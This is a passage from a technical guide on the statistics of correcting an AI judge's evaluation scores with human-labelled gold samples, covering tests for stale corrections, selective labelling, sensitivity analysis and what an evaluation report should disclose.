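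Some cases need more labels than the table lists. The persuasive mistakes also make the residuals more variable (σ = 0.49), so detecting that model's 8-point error takes about 295 labels. Testing a Rogan–Gladen correction for a 10-point error takes about 300 labels instead of 138, because dividing by J enlarges each residual.

These figures treat the old correction as a known number. That is appropriate if the team only wants to know whether −0.06 is right for the new outputs. If it wants to know whether the judge's errors have changed, it must also allow for sampling noise in the old estimate. With 200 old labels, detecting a 10-point change takes about 450 new labels instead of 138. For a 5-point change, no number of new labels gives an 80% chance of detecting it, because the noise in the old sample alone is too large.

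Testing several systems raises the chance of a false alarm, so Landesberg and Narayan, who tested four, required stronger evidence for each failure (p < 0.0125). But a stricter threshold also makes it easier for a bad correction to pass. Detecting a 10-point error with 80% power at that threshold takes about 197 labels. When a pass allows a team to reuse old labels, a missed failure usually does more harm than a false alarm.

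A team that wants positive evidence that the old correction still fits can run an *equivalence test*. It sets a tolerance in advance and reuses the correction only if a 90% interval for the remaining error lies entirely within that tolerance. Even if the old correction is exactly right, the team needs about 151 labels for an 80% chance of passing with a tolerance of 10 points, and about 604 with a tolerance of 5 points.

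### When to use the labels as a new gold sample

A fresh random sample large enough for a useful test can usually replace the old gold sample. With 138 fresh labels, the difference estimator has a margin of ±0.071, and the estimate doesn't depend on the old labels. The original 200 labels gave ±0.059, but that margin applies only to outputs like those in the old sample.

It takes far fewer fresh labels to improve on the old gold sample than to detect that its correction is off. If the correction is off by 5 points, about 52 fresh labels give a smaller typical error than the 200 old ones, but detecting the 5-point error takes about 553. If it is off by 10 points, 17 fresh labels are enough to do better than the old ones, although an estimate from so few is very imprecise.

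The test makes more sense when a team has many settings and wants to find the worst failures. For example, the team could label 30 outputs from each of ten systems, then collect full gold samples for the systems that fail the test. Each test has about a 74% chance of catching a 20-point error.

The team should not correct a failed system with only the labels that made it fail. With 30 labels, an observed error must be about 15 points to be significant, so if the true error is 10 points, nearly every failed test overstates it and a correction based on those labels overshoots. The team can avoid this by deciding before the test to use the fresh labels for a new correction whatever the result. If the test has already failed, the team can draw a new sample for the correction.

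### Why an accuracy gap is a poor substitute

Some teams use a simpler warning sign, the difference between the share of acceptable outputs in the old setting and in the new one. Afrin and Shihab call this the accuracy gap and show that it can be zero when a correction fails. In the running example, one gold sample had the right share of acceptable outputs but the wrong specificity. Its accuracy gap was zero, yet all three estimators gave wrong results. Rogan–Gladen was still correct with the gold sample that had a gap of 30 points.

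Afrin and Shihab also measured how well the gap predicts whether an adjustment fitted to a judge's probabilities on one task will help on another. They tested 1,176 combinations of judge, answering model and task pair.

In the main set of 448 combinations, the correlation between the accuracy gap and the harm from the old adjustment was 0.25 (interval −0.09 to 0.55). With answers from a second model, it was 0.09 (−0.11 to 0.34). Using the same labels to measure both the gap and the harm would have raised the measured correlation in the main set to 0.44. The judge's own error on 16 labelled answers from the new task was a better warning sign, and it predicted the adjusted judge's error with both answering models.

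They also built a test that rejects an old adjustment only when its error on the new task is provably above a tolerance. In simulations based on the real data, the test detected none of the bad adjustments with up to 256 labels per task, and only 13% with 1,024. It uses worst-case inequalities, so ordinary tests would detect more bad adjustments, but without the same guarantee.

Measuring an accuracy gap requires labels from the new task, and those labels were again better used to fit a new adjustment. With the second model's answers, an adjustment fitted on 16 new labels made the probabilities worse in 5% of cases, compared with 24% for an adjustment carried over from the old task. The study used only 40 questions per task and no human labels, so it provides little evidence about human judgments of quality.

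### What recorded data cannot rule out

None of these checks can show that reviewers chose outputs without regard to their true quality. In an earlier example, reviewers were three times as likely to pick an unacceptable output as an acceptable one among those the judge passed. Their labels looked exactly like those from random checks of a judge whose passes were 60% acceptable. The true score is 0.60 with the biased selection and 0.46 with the random checks, and no calculation on the recorded data can distinguish the two cases.

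This is an instance of a general result. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved that for any model in which labels are missing not at random, another in which they are missing at random fits the observed data equally well. The two models differ only in what they predict for the missing labels. *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (2026) uses a similar construction, in which two different labelling processes give the same distribution of observed data. Any statistic computed from those data has the same distribution under both processes, so no test of those data can distinguish them.

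Comparing recorded features, such as length or topic, is still worthwhile because it can reveal other mismatches. But Song and colleagues warn that a close match can create false confidence, since it provides no direct evidence about whether an output's true label affected its chance of being labelled. The mean-residual test has the same weakness if reviewers choose the new outputs the same way they chose the old ones, because both samples then have the same bias and the test passes.

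Song and colleagues describe a similar limit on checks for double-dipping. Developers of large language models often don't disclose their training data, so an evaluator may not be able to tell whether the judge has already seen the gold labels. Labels from a public benchmark carry this risk, which an evaluator can avoid by using new, unpublished labels.

More information has to come from how the team collects the labels. *Distribution-free predictive inference with instrumental variables* (2026) studies one source, an *instrument*, which changes the chance that an output gets a label but is unrelated to what the label would be. Suppose a team assigns outputs to two reviewers at random. The first labels 95% of her outputs and finds 60% of those acceptable. The second labels only 70% and finds 68% acceptable. If they apply the same standard and the difference is too large to be chance, the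 second reviewer must be skipping unacceptable outputs more often than acceptable ones. The first reviewer's labels also put the true share of acceptable outputs in her pile between 57%, if all the outputs she skipped were unacceptable, and 62%, if all were acceptable.

### A sensitivity analysis

When a team can't rule out selective labelling, it can calculate how strong the selection would have to be to change its conclusion. This calculation is short for an average score. Song and colleagues note that such methods are well developed in research on missing data but are not yet a systematic part of prediction-powered inference.

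Let Δ be the mean residual of the unchecked outputs minus that of the checked ones, and let u be the share of outputs that are unchecked. Then

true score = corrected score + u × Δ,

apart from sampling noise. Suppose reviewers picked the 200 gold outputs themselves, and the labels happen to match the running example. The corrected score is 0.60, with an interval from 0.541 to 0.659, and the team wants to claim that more than half of the 10,000 outputs are acceptable. Here u is 0.98, because nobody checked 9,800 of them.

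The lower end of the interval falls to 0.50 when Δ is −0.042. This would happen if 75.5% of the unchecked outputs that the judge passed were acceptable, compared with 81.8% in the gold sample. To produce that difference, reviewers choosing among the judge's passes would only have to be about 1.5 times as likely to pick an acceptable output as an unacceptable one. The estimate itself falls to 0.50 when Δ is −0.102, which would require them to be about 2.3 times as likely.

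The team can judge whether such a Δ is plausible by comparing it with the differences between groups it did record. In the length example, the mean residuals for short and long outputs differed by 0.16, almost four times the magnitude of the −0.042 needed to undermine the claim. A team with differences that large should not make the claim.

A random draw is much less fragile. Suppose a script drew the 200 outputs and reviewers skipped 20 of them. Only the skipped tenth of the sample is in doubt, so u is 0.10. With 180 labels, the lower end of the interval is 0.538, and Δ would have to reach about −0.38 to bring it down to 0.50. For that to happen, the judge would have to have wrongly passed at least 44% of the skipped outputs, compared with 12% of the labelled ones. The team can check this directly by asking a more experienced reviewer to label the 20 skipped outputs.

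For a comparison between two models, only the difference between their values of u × Δ matters. If the same selection affects both models equally, the errors cancel. This may be why, in Arawjo's simulations of labels missing not at random, the most reliable tests compared two conditions on the same labelled items. Arawjo still advises researchers to disclose that the sample was not random.

### Which repair fits which violation

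The table lists the main violations.

| Violation | How it shows | What still works | Repair | What to claim if repair is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The share of acceptable outputs differs, but the judge's error rates don't | Fresh labels give a different share but the same sensitivity and specificity | Rogan–Gladen | Draw a fresh random sample | The Rogan–Gladen score, on the stated assumption of equal error rates |
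| The mix of recorded features differs | Lengths, topics or languages have different shares | All three estimators, with density-ratio weights, if nothing unrecorded matters | Weight the labels, and add some in thinly covered groups | A score for the groups that the gold sample covers |
| Something unrecorded differs, such as a new topic | Only fresh labels can show it | No estimator reliably | Draw a fresh random sample | A score for the earlier period or setting only |
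| People checked some judge labels more often than others | The judge's pass rate differs between the gold sample and the target outputs | Conditional calibration, or any estimator with 1/π weights | Record π and use the weights | The conditional calibration score, if only the judge's label affected selection |
| Some outputs had no chance of a check | A judge label or group has no gold labels | None | Check a few at random | Worst-case bounds |
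| Reviewers chose or skipped outputs by instinct | Only in the records of how people worked | None | Draw by lot and label every output drawn | The value of Δ that would overturn the conclusion |
| Reviewers saw the judge's verdict | Reviewers without the verdict give different labels | None | Relabel with the verdict hidden | Agreement with reviewers who saw the verdict |
| The team tuned the judge on the gold labels | The judge makes more mistakes on fresh labels | Human labels alone | Use separate labels for the correction | The human average, with its wider margin |
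| Developers tuned the system on the gold prompts | Quality is lower on other prompts | Rogan–Gladen, if the error rates are unchanged | Build a gold sample from unseen prompts | Quality on the tuned prompts only |
| A new model has no labels of its own | A few labels show different error rates | Rogan–Gladen, if the error rates are unchanged | Label outputs from each model | At most, that a model with a much lower raw score is probably worse |
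| The judge changed | Its labels on the anchors change | Any estimator, after a rerun | Run the new judge on the gold outputs | Raw scores, with a marked break at the change |
| The definition of "acceptable" changed | Reviewers relabel old outputs differently | None for the new definition | Relabel the gold sample | Quality under the old definition |

Several violations can occur together, and a repair for one may leave another in place. Weighting can't correct for the team having already used the labels to tune the judge. A new random sample avoids most of these problems if people label every item without seeing the judge's verdicts and the judge's developers have no access to it.

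Teams should not run every estimator and report the one they like best. When J or the gap in J looks bad, Fiedler advises choosing a more robust design if possible and making a weaker claim.

### What a report should state

Readers can't judge a correction from the corrected score and its interval alone. They also need the following:

- *The sampling frame.* Which outputs the score describes, over which dates, and which ones the team excluded.
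- *The labelling probabilities.* How the team chose the gold sample, each group's chance of selection, and how many selected outputs have no label and why.
- *The labels.* Who made them, under which rubric, whether they saw the judge's verdict, how often two people agreed and how the team settled disagreements. If the trusted labels came from another AI model, the report should name it.
- *Dates and versions.* The exact versions of the evaluated model, the judge and its prompt, and the dates of the judge scores and human labels.
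- *Every use of the gold labels.* This includes choosing prompts or thresholds, giving the judge examples, and informally reading its mistakes. Arawjo counts even small prompt changes made after looking at disagreements.
- *Sharing across models.* Whether each model has its own gold labels. Fiedler argues that teams should have to justify sharing them, and should report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J with intervals, plus the gap in J for comparisons.
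- *The results.* The raw score, the average of the human labels alone, the corrected score, the estimator's name and the sources of uncertainty that the interval covers. If the team tested an old correction, it should give the number of fresh labels and the interval for the remaining error, because the word "passed" could describe 30 labels or 600.

Song and colleagues recommend reporting the human-only result because a large gap between it and the corrected score can reveal a problem. They also warn that a narrow interval doesn't prove that the judge is accurate or that the assumptions hold.

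Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition. If the judge agrees with people on every item in a sample that small, the residuals are all zero and the formula treats the judge as perfect. But a judge that is wrong on 5% of outputs would still agree with people on all 30 about a fifth of the time. In that case, Arawjo suggests adding two artificial items to each condition, one where the judge scores too high and one where it scores too low, and disclosing them. This widens the interval without moving the estimated bias from zero.

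For the running example, a short statement could read as follows:

> This score covers all 10,000 answers that version 4.1 of the assistant gave in November. A script drew 200 of them at random, and two reviewers labelled each of the 200 without seeing the judge's verdict. We fixed the judge's version and prompt before the draw and used these labels only for this correction. The judge passed 66% of all answers. The human labels alone put the share of acceptable answers at 60%, ± 7 points, and the difference estimator puts it at 60%, ± 6 points. Both margins cover only sampling error. The judge's sensitivity was 0.90 ± 0.05 and its specificity 0.70 ± 0.10. All the labels come from version 4.1 of the assistant, and we have not tested the correction on any other version.
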